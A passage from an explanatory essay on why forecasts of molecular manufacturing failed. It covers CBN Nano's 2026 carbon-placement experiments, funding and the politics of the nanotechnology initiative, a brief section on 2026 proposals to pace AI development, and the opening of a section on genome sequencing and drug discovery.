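| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

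That makes 24 failures in 351 attempts. In nine of the failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surrounding surface instead of delivering its carbon.

The calculated bond strengths gave little reason to expect these rates. The carbon's bond to the tool came out at 5.200 electronvolts (a unit of energy) and its bond to the chip at 5.139. Since the two are so close, you might expect either bond to break, with the carbon perhaps staying on the tool slightly more often. Instead, it nearly always stayed on the chip.

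The surface made a large difference. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes CBN's work with the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen covering. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, and the researchers couldn't reliably plan a structure that took more than about five steps.

They then redesigned the tool to take advantage of this. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool delivered no carbon. It removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

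These results call for some caution. The researchers identify what they have built by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. For the four-atom chain, the simulated image has a detail that the real image lacks, and they attribute this to the microscope's resolution. All of them work or have worked for CBN, which has filed patents on parts of the method and keeps the underlying data proprietary. Replication by another laboratory would make the results much more convincing. Still, an error seems unlikely to produce the same results hundreds of times, and to change them in the predicted direction when the chemists swap one atom in the tool.

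*Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 commentary written for supporters of cryonics, concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental barriers. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them, so its supporters badly want molecular repair machines to be possible. Even so, the conclusion seems right, because a single tool made a chosen bond at a chosen place without extra fingers, an enzyme or water. The 54% on bare silicon shows that Smalley was right to see sticky fingers as a real difficulty, but chemists could design around it.

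His list of reactions is still short. CBN's tools can put a carbon pair on silicon, join one carbon pair to another and remove silicon atoms. In an earlier experiment, they removed hydrogen atoms in 27 of 28 trials. A machine that makes almost anything would need many more reactions.

### A hundred steps in a row

A reaction that works 93% of the time is impressive chemistry, but a factory would need far better. The chance of completing all four steps in the table without a failure is the product of the four rates:

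0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

About 70% of attempts would therefore produce the full pattern, which has only eight carbon atoms. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07% (one attempt in 1,400). The unrounded success rate, 184/197, gives 0.11%. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a tool could fail on no more than about seven steps in ten million.

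The 100 successes in 100 attempts at liquid-nitrogen temperature don't show that kind of reliability. A tool that fails 3% of the time would still succeed in all 100 attempts about one time in twenty.

All these calculations assume that nobody catches mistakes. The National Research Council pointed out in 2006 that errors accumulate as the number of parts grows, and that factories and living things avoid this by removing bad parts before the next stage. Suppose a builder makes a hundred-step product as ten blocks of ten steps each, and throws away any block with a fault. A block comes out right 48% of the time, so the builder needs to make about 21 blocks to get ten good ones, which takes roughly 200 steps. Making the whole product in one go and checking it only at the end would take about 140,000 steps on average for each good one. But the builder would also have to lift and join the blocks,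 and nobody has done that with structures like CBN's.

CBN's researchers can already check their work, because they take an image after each step. Blue and colleagues also report a simple repair. While making a pattern of gaps in the silicon, they dislodged an extra atom, which stayed loose on the surface until they removed it with another tool. A misplaced carbon pair would probably be harder to correct, since it bonds firmly to whatever it lands on.

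### What a factory would still need

Speed is the largest gap. CBN's researchers stop to take an image each time they move the tool 0.05 nanometres closer, whereas Drexler expected a million operations a second. Even at a million atoms a second, a single tool would need about 1.6 billion years to place the about 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. A factory would need an immense number of tools working at once to make anything large enough to hold.

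The tools would also have to be reloadable. Each of CBN's carbon tools is a molecule that works only once. After it transfers its pair of carbon atoms, the researchers move to an unused one nearby. This is practical in a laboratory, where a surface can hold plenty of spares, but a machine running at Drexler's speed would use up a million tools a second.

The products also differ in shape from those Drexler proposed. CBN's longest carbon chain has four atoms, and its carbon patterns lie along the surface of the chip. Blue and colleagues cut an L-shaped hollow by removing about ten silicon atoms in a row. Drexler's gears and bearings would be solid objects with strong bonds running in all directions.

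The experiments also don't test most of Jones's challenges. At 4 kelvin, thermal energy is only about a seventy-fifth of what it is at room temperature, so these results can't show how a machine would behave when warm. CBN might build parts at low temperature and use them at room temperature, as chipmakers use vacuum chambers to make chips that work in open air. But the parts would have to keep their shape as they warmed up, which is Jones's first challenge, and his questions about friction, the motor and the inlet would remain.

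Twenty years after Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Jones wrote in *The slow road to digital matter* that he didn't think researchers had made much progress on the six challenges. He noted that work closer to biology had gone further. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for molecular motors, and Ned Seeman founded the field that builds structures and devices out of DNA. CBN's results do count as progress on the sixth challenge, the path, because they come from the route Freitas favoured, through scanning probe microscopes, but they don't show that Drexler's route, from soft machines to diamond, would work.

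The forecasts of sudden change relied on a feedback loop in which machines build copies of themselves, and CBN is nowhere near that. Its chemists make the tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, and a laboratory microscope positions them. Nobody has used one mechanosynthetic tool to make any part of another.

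## Why did so few people try to build an assembler?

The best tools for building an assembler are ones only an assembler could easily make. Engineers would have to start with cruder tools and improve them over many years, and they could sell almost nothing they made along the way. The main open attempt, the Nanofactory Collaboration, listed 25 participants in its first decade, only one of whom did experiments.

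### The first set of tools

The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to build its factory from the same kind of diamond-like parts that the factory would make. Once one factory existed, it could make parts for more, but the parts for the first would have to be made another way.

In 2007 Freitas and Merkle finished a three-year computer study of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences. Together, the tools could in theory build diamond, carbon nanotubes and copies of themselves, and the study covered how to reload each tool after use. But Freitas and Merkle knew that an experimenter would have to make the first set by cruder means, putting the right atoms on the end of a microscope tip.

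Craftsmen solved this kind of problem when they built the first accurate lathes with worse tools, then used the lathes to make better tools. But even a mediocre lathe is worth buying, while a tool that can put two carbon atoms on a cold crystal is useful only to researchers.

Chipmakers are more like the lathe makers, because each generation of chips helps to pay for the next. The Foresight Institute's *Science and technology roadmaps for nanotechnology* points out that the semiconductor industry's roadmap planned the next generation of a technology that was already a commercial success. But the first assemblers would be useful mainly for building better assemblers, so even a patient investor might fund the hard part and then lose the profits to a latecomer.

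The Collaboration expected the first demonstration of mechanosynthesis on diamond to bring in large amounts of corporate and government money. That was reasonable, but the demonstration itself needed funding first.

### Twenty-two theorists and one experimenter

The Nanofactory Collaboration lists 22 participants as contributing theory. Two others worked on illustration or finding investors. The only experimenter was Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham.

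Moriarty had started out as a critic. In a long debate with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, he called even the simplest proposed reaction nearly impossible in practice, and asked how an experimenter could find one tool with another. He began discussing the problem with Freitas in January 2005. Their discussions led to a five-year grant of £1.53 million (about $3 million) from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, according to a press release from the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008). The team was to have one postdoctoral researcher, four PhD students and a new low-temperature microscope. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* praised Moriarty for seeking funding and doing the experiment when the theorists had only computer models.

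The work began in October 2008. After ten months on diamond, the team had a few poor images and moved to silicon.

The theorists had mostly calculated what would happen when a known tool met a clean surface, but the team had to produce both in the laboratory. Silicon is easy to prepare. It forms large flat areas when it is heated to about 1,200°C with an electric current and then cooled. Diamond takes much more work. The team also needed to see the diamond's atoms with a force microscope, which detects the pull between tip and surface, so it can work without an electric current. No group published such an image until 2010. Without one, an experimenter couldn't have known whether they had added an atom to the diamond.

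The tip caused the most lasting trouble. Repairs on diamond were slow, and even on silicon the tip didn't always stay the same from one measurement to the next. In a talk described in the Foresight Institute's *2013 conference video*, Moriarty explained that the tip vibrated 25,000 times a second and its atoms could shift on each cycle. One remedy was to stick a football-shaped carbon molecule to the tip and scan it over a single atom on the surface, which produces a picture of the molecule. Another was to have software search for adjustments that restored a good tip.

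Calculations of bond strengths don't reveal these problems, because the theorist chooses where the tool's atoms are. A later Nottingham project, UKRI's *Training a Nanorobot to Build a Molecule*, still described constantly having to check and adjust the probe as a major obstacle to automatic imaging.

Moriarty hadn't entirely given up on diamond, and at the 2013 conference he said collaborators in Australia had made some promising samples. But he had become cautious about dates. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he suggested that, on an optimistic view, researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but with no practical way to make them in quantity.

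He then tried to build one. Moriarty, Jarvis and colleagues (2015) called the work "unashamedly fundamental science" in their grant proposal, *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, and said they had no commercial application in mind. The research council, however, wanted applicants to describe their work's likely impact. Moriarty (2015) recalled in *Seduced by the Dark Side* that he disliked this rule so much that he stopped submitting grant applications when it came in. This time he and his colleagues offered a blog, a video game and a rock song as impact, and the council funded the project.

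So public money was available for some of this research, at least in Britain. The Foresight Institute's *UK takes lead in the nanotechnology that matters* describes three other projects with related aims. A Liverpool group wanted a computer-controlled machine that could assemble molecules in three dimensions, a Brunel group wanted a language for instructing it, and an Oxford group was copying the ribosome. None of these groups was trying to build the diamond tools that the Collaboration had designed.

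### Starting with proteins

Drexler first proposed his own route, from designed proteins to stiffer machines, in a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, five years before *Engines of Creation*.

This route largely avoids the problem of the first tool, because cells already make proteins in enormous numbers. Companies also sell proteins as medicines and as enzymes in washing powder, so a company that got better at designing them could make money long before anyone had an assembler.

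Protein design turned out to be very hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines most of what it can do. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and nearly all of them are useless.

Drexler had a good reason to think engineers could cope with this. Biologists predicting how a natural protein folds have to take the sequence they are given, but a designer can pick one that folds reliably and ignore any whose fold is hard to predict.

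But the designer still has to work out which sequences those are. Thousands of small attractions and repulsions hold a protein together or push it apart, and they almost cancel. The folded chain is typically more stable than the unfolded one by only about the strength of a few weak bonds, so small errors in estimating each force can make the prediction for the whole protein completely wrong. The intended shape also has to be more stable than every other shape the chosen sequence could take.

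Progress in protein design was slow. In 1997 Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo at the California Institute of Technology used a computer to choose the whole sequence of a small protein, with 28 amino acids. In 2003, 22 years after Drexler's paper, a group led by David Baker at the University of Washington made a protein with 93 amino acids and a shape unknown in nature. It held its shape but had no other function.

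A machine part has to perform a task, which is harder to design for. In 2008 Baker's group tested 59 designed enzymes for a simple chemical reaction. Eight showed measurable activity, and the researchers improved one of them more than 200-fold by making random mutations and keeping the best variants. Drexler was right in 2006 that people could design and make a new protein within weeks, but that speed is less useful when most of the designs don't work.

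There was also little demand for stiff parts that fit together. Customers wanted proteins that would stick to a virus or speed up a reaction in water. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler described "40 years of disappointing progress", which he thought had ended when AI made protein design much easier. He still expected the protein route to need several more generations of materials and devices.

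### The banknote company

Meanwhile, some of the Collaboration's theorists had gone to work for a secretive start-up called Nanofactory. In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, Wang reports that Jeremy Barton joined in 2009 as its second employee and set up its experimental programme. Wang was one of the company's first investors and took its history from an AI summary. A researcher's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says he joined in 2008, so the company may be slightly older. The work grew into CBN Nano Technologies, which was incorporated in 2017 and whose carbon-placement results appeared in 2026.

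CBN stands for Canadian Bank Note, a company that prints currency and passports. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) calls CBN Nano a "sister company" of Canadian Bank Note and announces C$40 million of public money for a C$220 million project. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the other C$180 million would come from Canadian Bank Note. Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) describes the project as a five-year plan.

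A security mark for banknotes may be the best idea anyone has had for a first product using this technology. The Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills* gives the example of a microscopic material in a banknote that only a special scanner could detect. Such a mark needs very little material, and it is worth paying for because hardly anyone else can make it.

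For years, the company published almost nothing about its experiments. Damian Allis, a chemist who worked with the Collaboration and then with CBN, wrote that the academic papers stopped in 2011 and "lots and lots" of patent applications took their place. An outsider searching the scientific literature around 2020 could easily have concluded that everyone had given up.

CBN's first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (Huff, Blue, McCallum and colleagues, August 2025), described a tool built around a single germanium atom with four short arms. Three of the arms are legs that bond to a silicon surface, and the fourth points upwards and ends in one carbon atom and two hydrogens. The paper also gave rules for designing such tools, including that the legs should match the spacing of the silicon atoms and the body should be rigid.

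Designed tools like this are a good answer to Moriarty's problem with tips, because the experimenter can switch to a new one instead of repairing the old one. When announcing the paper, Allis said the work was partly "identifying where one should start walking in the first place". By then the start-up had been operating for about sixteen years.

The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas and Merkle are research fellows, published their development pathway in the same year. The Collaboration calls it the first known comprehensive account of an experimental route to a nanofactory. On their *Nanofactory Roadmap* page, Freitas and Merkle date this report "2008/2025" and two companion surveys of the necessary equipment "2009/2025" and "2010/2025", so they had apparently written most of it long before publication. Wang compared CBN's published work with one of the surveys and judged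 that CBN had shown or strongly implied 60–70% of the early requirements. He also noted what was missing, including work on diamond and a single workstation with several tools operating together.

### How quantum computing kept going

A field can survive with nothing to sell. Quantum computing also began as theory in the 1980s, when Paul Benioff, Richard Feynman and David Deutsch described computers that would use the behaviour of very small systems. For about ten years, only a few theorists worked on it.

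In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a method by which a large quantum computer could factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Much of the world's encryption depended on factoring being too slow to be practical, so governments had an obvious reason to fund research on quantum computers. Shor had also proved that the method would work on such a machine. Sceptics could still doubt that anyone would build one, but there was now little dispute about what it would be used for.

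Molecular manufacturing promised far more than code-breaking, but its uses depended on detailed designs for factories and medical robots that nobody could test. Funders who doubted the designs had no proof that they would work.

Quantum computing researchers also had a sequence of small machines to build. In 1995 physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology carried out a basic logic operation on one trapped ion, using techniques developed for atomic clocks. In 2001 researchers at IBM and Stanford used seven quantum bits, or qubits, to factor 15. The calculation had no practical use, but the increase in qubits was easy to see. Theorists had meanwhile given experimenters a target by showing that a long calculation can succeed on imperfect hardware if each operation's error rate is below a certain threshold.

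The comparison isn't perfect, because mechanosynthesis had some early successes too. Moriarty told GiveWell about two groups that had used microscope tips to join atoms or molecules, one in 1999 and one in 2000. Few people followed up on their work. A measure like the qubit count would have helped, because the next group could have used it to show it had got further. Success rates like those CBN reported in 2026 might now serve as that measure.

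### What the money bought

Advocates of molecular manufacturing often say it failed for lack of money, and it did receive little funding in the early years.

| Effort | Money | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Nanofactory Collaboration, 2001–07 | About $0.2 million a year in time and equipment | Tool designs and simulations |
| Moriarty's first grant, from 2008 | £1.53 million over five years | A mechanical switch on silicon; better control of tips |
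| CBN Nano, from 2019 | C$220 million planned over five years | Repeated placement of carbon on silicon |

Moriarty's group had no experience with this kind of force microscopy in 2008, but by early 2015 his grant, along with others, had helped it publish seventeen papers on the technique. But a professor with a handful of students couldn't also invent new tool molecules, synthesise them and build a new kind of microscope. CBN's 2025 paper has 33 authors. It's hard to see how the 2026 experiments could have happened without a team of roughly that size, so money did matter.

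The Collaboration's own budget is harder to defend. It ideally wanted $1 million to $5 million a year, or at most $25 million over the five years it had in mind. From 2008 to 2010, its participants had close to $1 million a year, largely thanks to Moriarty's grant, but nobody added a carbon atom to diamond.

CBN planned to spend about C$44 million a year, several times the top of the range. Its actual spending is less clear. In a summary, Wang mentions a report of about $30.6 million in total funding but doesn't explain what that includes. Even that amount would roughly cover the Collaboration's ideal budget for five years. Yet CBN's researchers did not publish results resembling the first stage of the plan until 2026, and they got those results on silicon, the easier material.

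It seems plausible that ten well-funded groups in 2005 would have tried ten different approaches, and that one of them might have found CBN's method much sooner. But those groups would still have had to get from placing a few atoms to building a factory, and nobody has a good estimate of what that would cost.

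## Did politics and a change of meaning stop molecular manufacturing?

Drexler and J. Storrs Hall, who guessed 2010 in the *Wired* poll, largely blame politics for the lack of assemblers. They say established scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology", collected the public money that came with it, spent it on nanoscale materials and then dismissed the machines that had made the word exciting. Public records support much of this. But the dispute started too late to explain why nobody had built an assembler by 2000, and even researchers who got money needed many years to place a few carbon atoms.

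### The accusation

In *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) wrote that Feynman's idea of building with atom-by-atom control had made "nanotechnology" a buzzword and started a worldwide race. Specialists in other fields then stretched the definition to cover any technology with nanoscale features, which let them "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique". Drexler thought the resulting coalition distrusted Feynman's idea and feared public concern about its dangers.

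Hall generalized the argument in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, citing Machiavelli's observation that an innovator makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old arrangements. He argued that when a large amount of public money becomes available, those people are the best placed to claim it, and they have a reason to discredit the newcomer whose idea attracted it.

### What the documents show

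President Bill Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. In *Remarks on Science and Technology Investments*, Clinton (2000) quoted Feynman's question about what would happen "if we could arrange the atoms one by one". He asked his audience to imagine a device no bigger than a sugar cube that could hold everything in the Library of Congress. SpaceNews quoted supporting budget documents that described the essence of nanotechnology as working "atom by atom, to create large structures".

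Clinton used this imagery, but he credited it to Feynman and didn't mention Drexler. His other examples were very strong, light materials and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size, neither of which needs an assembler. *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom* (Amato, 1999), a government brochure for the public, contrasted futurists "steeped in the culture of science fiction" with more cautious, established researchers. The Initiative's planners were keeping their distance from people like Drexler before the programme began.

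The money is harder to trace. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) proposed raising spending from $270 million to $497 million in one year, with about 70% of the new money going to universities. It divided the total by type of activity under five headings, such as $195 million for fundamental research and $87 million for research infrastructure. None of the headings was molecular manufacturing, and a division by activity doesn't show how much would go to materials.

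The first $270 million was already funding research that agencies classed as nanotechnology. A reader commenting at The New Atlantis dismissed the story of a hijacked programme as a "futurists' fable", which is fair in one respect, because there had been no federal assembler programme to hijack. Drexler's meaning of the word was also never the only one. A Japanese paper used "nano-technology" in a different sense in 1974, according to Fourmilab's review of one of his later books.

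Still, the shared name brought in money. Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* quotes a critic, Johnson, who conceded that if materials scientists had called their work something else, the funding for national nanotechnology programmes might not exist.

The best evidence for Drexler's side comes from 2003, when Congress wrote the Initiative into law. The Congressional Record (2003) for 7 May contains the House bill and the debate on it. In discussing nanotechnology, one congressman looked forward to average lifespans of 120 years, partly thanks to small rockets in the bloodstream, while another praised stain-resistant trousers and sunscreen.

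The House bill ordered a study to determine whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, identify the main barriers, estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which the president signed on 3 December, instead orders a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew worked. An industry newsletter, quoted in Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce*, compared the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

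The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, also lobbied against the House provision. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) collected statements from both sides, including one from Nathan Tinker of the Alliance. Tinker said the group's leaders had complained about the provision to the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee handling the bill. They wanted the government to focus on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so". When Senator Ron Wyden introduced the final text on 18 November 2003, he said that the Alliance supported it (Congressional Record, 2003).

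Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's director, mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study. None of these documents shows who rewrote the clause or why. But the lobbying probably worked, because a trade group asked senators' staff to act against a provision and it then disappeared.

The decision was more of an insult than a practical loss, because Congress had dropped a study, not a research programme, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) examined Drexler's factories anyway. The law also kept the House bill's study on the safe development of nanotechnology, with "self-replicating nanoscale machines" still on its list of topics, even though Congress had decided not to investigate whether such machines were feasible.

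### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler himself had imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Starting from one replicator, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 69 billion. If the raw materials never ran out, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Such a runaway swarm was called "grey goo".

Few people worried much about this while nanotechnology was obscure. Then Bill Joy published his warning in *Wired* less than three months after Clinton's speech, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of nanobots that kills people. Scientists who worked on coatings and powders now had to answer questions about whether nanotechnology could end the world.

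They could have said that assemblers might be possible but that engineers could build them safely, for instance as fixed factory machinery that can't operate outside the factory. Drexler himself later held this view, but it takes some explaining, and it was much quicker to say that no such machine could exist. In his last letter to Drexler in 2003, Smalley added to his chemical arguments by accusing Drexler and his allies of having "scared our children" and promising that the self-copying nanobot would never exist.

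Businesses had a similar motive. Companies selling ordinary products, such as nano-coated trousers, had nothing to gain from a government report on whether nanomachines could copy themselves. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor whose comments Rawstern collected, thought that companies found advanced nanotechnology "spooky" and expected public alarm to make ordinary products harder to sell. In the House debate, a Texas congressman had already cited nuclear power and genetically modified food as technologies that suffered from public distrust.

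This helps to explain why people accepted, with little scrutiny, the weak claim that molecular manufacturing would never work, when they might have settled for saying it would not work for a long time. It doesn't show that Smalley was insincere, and his belief could have been true even if it was convenient.

### Could the rest of the world have ignored it?

Jones does not find the political explanation convincing. In *The slow road to digital matter*, he points out that distinguished old scientists don't control science, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career. The arguments were also mainly American and didn't bind anyone elsewhere, and the United States did not dominate the wider field. He asks why China hasn't achieved molecular manufacturing if it is easy.

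The timing mostly supports Jones. Drexler published his first paper on the subject in 1981, nineteen years before the Initiative and twenty years before Smalley said "never". In that time, nobody built an assembler and almost nobody tried. Funders neglected the idea, but no nanotechnology coalition existed yet to suppress it.

Funding did come later, outside the United States. A British research council gave Moriarty's team £1.53 million, and the work began five years after the American law passed. Politics did not cause the team's problems with its microscope tips. The start-up that became CBN Nano Technologies began around 2009 and published its carbon-placement results in 2026, about seventeen years later. If a well-funded American laboratory had started in 2001 and worked at the same pace, it would have reached this result in about 2018, three years after the date by which Drexler had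 expected a complete assembler.

Drexler reasonably answers that a field with more laboratories would have moved faster. The 2003 law authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years, while the Nanofactory Collaboration ideally wanted at most $25 million over five years, less than 0.7% of that amount. The government programme promoted itself with Feynman's idea of arranging atoms, and it could have afforded to spend 1% of its budget on finding out whether anyone could do it.

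Jones's point about careers also needs qualifying. To prove Smalley wrong, a young chemist would have needed a special microscope, custom-made molecules and perhaps a decade, and would first have had to convince a grant committee. The people who finally did it worked for a company backed by a banknote printer. China's failure to build an assembler is good evidence that the job is hard, but it is far from proof that the American quarrel did no harm, because China's funders may have read the same American reports and copied the same priorities.

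Politics probably delayed the field by some years and made it lose several possible approaches. But politics can't explain most of the gap between the forecasts and what a laboratory can do now, which is place carbon atoms one pair at a time.

### What the renamed field produced

*The Once & Future Nano King* (McCray, 2013) describes Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* as a turn away from the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler now considered too vague and too politicised, partly because of his own writings. McCray agrees with Jones that nanotechnology is best understood as a way of organising research across different sciences.

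That research produced very useful things, such as lipid nanoparticles, the tiny fatty capsules that carry the messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. RNA breaks down easily and can't readily enter a cell by itself. The capsule protects the RNA until a cell swallows the capsule. Acidity inside the cell then changes the electric charge on some of the fats, which helps the RNA escape. Manufacturers make the capsules by mixing ingredients that self-assemble, not by positioning individual molecules.

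Quantum dots are crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size, so a manufacturer can choose the colour of a screen's light by growing larger or smaller crystals. Their discoverers and developers won the 2023 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In chipmaking, the newest factories that the National Research Council described in 2006 made circuits with wires as narrow as 90 nanometres, and chipmakers have since made them far narrower.

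Computer chips explain a good deal about the boom in nanotechnology investment. Many speakers in the 2003 debates repeated a National Science Foundation forecast of a $1 trillion market by 2015. ETC Group, a campaign organisation critical of the technology, estimated the market at about $45 billion at the time. It also reported predictions that nanoscale circuits would take over the silicon chip market, which was on course to exceed $300 billion a year. Under a definition based on size, the chip industry counts as nanotechnology once its parts shrink below 100 nanometres, even if it sells no more chips than before.

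Investors needed profitable new companies, and there were few. In 2004 Nanosys, a Californian start-up with many patents and hardly any products, tried to raise about $100 million on the stock market. It withdrew the offer that summer, blaming market conditions, and the excitement over nanotechnology shares faded. Nanosys later found a market for quantum dots in screens. Lane and Kalil (2005), two former Clinton officials, complained that the government's commitment had also levelled off. By 2013, fewer researchers were adding the prefix "nano" to make their ideas more appealing, according to *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (Physics Today, 2013).

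Vaccines and better screens didn't sustain the original forecast, because these products don't build on each other in the way it required. A better quantum dot doesn't help make a vaccine capsule, and neither does much to speed up the next round of nanotechnology. These products also don't lead towards an assembler, and Lewis reports in *A bird's eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* that Drexler thinks very few current nanotechnologies do. "Nanotechnology" succeeded as a set of separate industries, and people came to associate the word with products such as sunscreen.

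### The same fear, with richer companies

The nanotechnology trade group wanted Congress to ignore the ambitious forecast, whereas the leading AI companies make ambitious forecasts themselves and use them to raise private money. Sceptical scientists on a grant committee can do little to stop them. Governments could stop them, and in 2026 some of the pressure on governments to act came from inside the AI industry.

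In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the call.

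In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) opposed a general pause but proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, adding the wait would lengthen that interval to eight or nine months. The time until forecast dates would then grow by a third to a half, but AI would still be helping to build AI.

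The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reported that Casar also wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither ban is law. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

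Nanotechnology's leaders calmed public fears by calling the dangerous machine impossible, and then there seemed little reason to fund or ban it. AI's leaders instead call the dangerous machine likely, and their critics suspect self-interest here too. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

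Jones's question about China applies even more strongly to AI, since Chinese companies already make the best AI models that anyone can download. An American ban would bind only American companies unless other countries joined it. But if a ban held and the forecast dates for AI passed without the predicted advances, that would not be evidence that the forecasters had been wrong about the technology.

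## Why did cheap DNA sequencing not make medicines cheaper to find?

Biotechnology had little of the political trouble that held back molecular manufacturing. Governments and companies funded it generously, and DNA sequencing, its best-known tool, improved faster than computer chips. The cost of sequencing a person's DNA has fallen more than 100,000-fold since 2001. Yet new medicines kept getting more expensive to find until about 2010, and the improvement since then has been modest. Sequencing gives researchers more ideas to try, but drug companies spend most of their research money on ideas that turn out not to work.

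### A patient in 2010

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the complete human DNA sequence, began in 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years for $3 billion. It ran ahead of schedule, as Kurzweil often pointed out. Francis Collins headed the American institute in charge of it. In *Shattuck Lecture — Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999), he imagined a visit to the doctor in 2010.

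The patient, John, is 23, smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and has high cholesterol. His father died at 48, and heart attacks run on that side of the family. John gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests and gets the results in a week. His lifetime risk is 70% for coronary artery disease, 40% for lung cancer and 23% for colon cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45. John decides to stop smoking because of the lung cancer result.

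Much of this advice doesn't depend on John's genome. A doctor in 1999 could already have told him to stop smoking and treated his cholesterol with a statin, a type of drug on sale since 1987. Three of the genes in his test results were hypothetical, because Collins assumed that somebody would find them by 2010. The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called the scenario optimistic and said there was little investment in the studies it would need.

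Collins was more careful about cures, writing that new drugs and gene therapies would generally take many more years of intensive research. President Clinton was less careful when the first survey of the genome was finished in June 2000. The White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via Satellite)* (2000) records his prediction that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes", but cancer still kills more than 1,600 Americans a day.

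### Ten years later

*Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins and McKusick, 2001) predicted that genetic prediction of disease and drug response would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". By 2010 it mostly hadn't. Scientific American quoted Collins as saying that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest". He told HealthDay (2010) that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away, so the expected wait was no shorter than in 2001. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's predicted dates for molecular manufacturing had slipped in much the same way.

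Collins also objected to what he called a "wave of cynicism". He told Big Think that nobody who understood the path from a basic discovery to a treatment could have promised to overturn medicine in a year or two, and he hoped he never had. That's fair, but the story of John was a forecast for about eleven years ahead, and critics could reasonably hold him to it. Joyner and Paneth did so in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (2019), twenty years after the lecture.

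### Two curves

The NHGRI, the institute Collins led, has published the cost of sequencing at its centres since 2001. Its figures include labour, chemicals and machines, but not the work of assembling the sequence or finding and interpreting unusual variants. In January 2008 the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once, and costs began to fall much faster than the pace of Moore's law.

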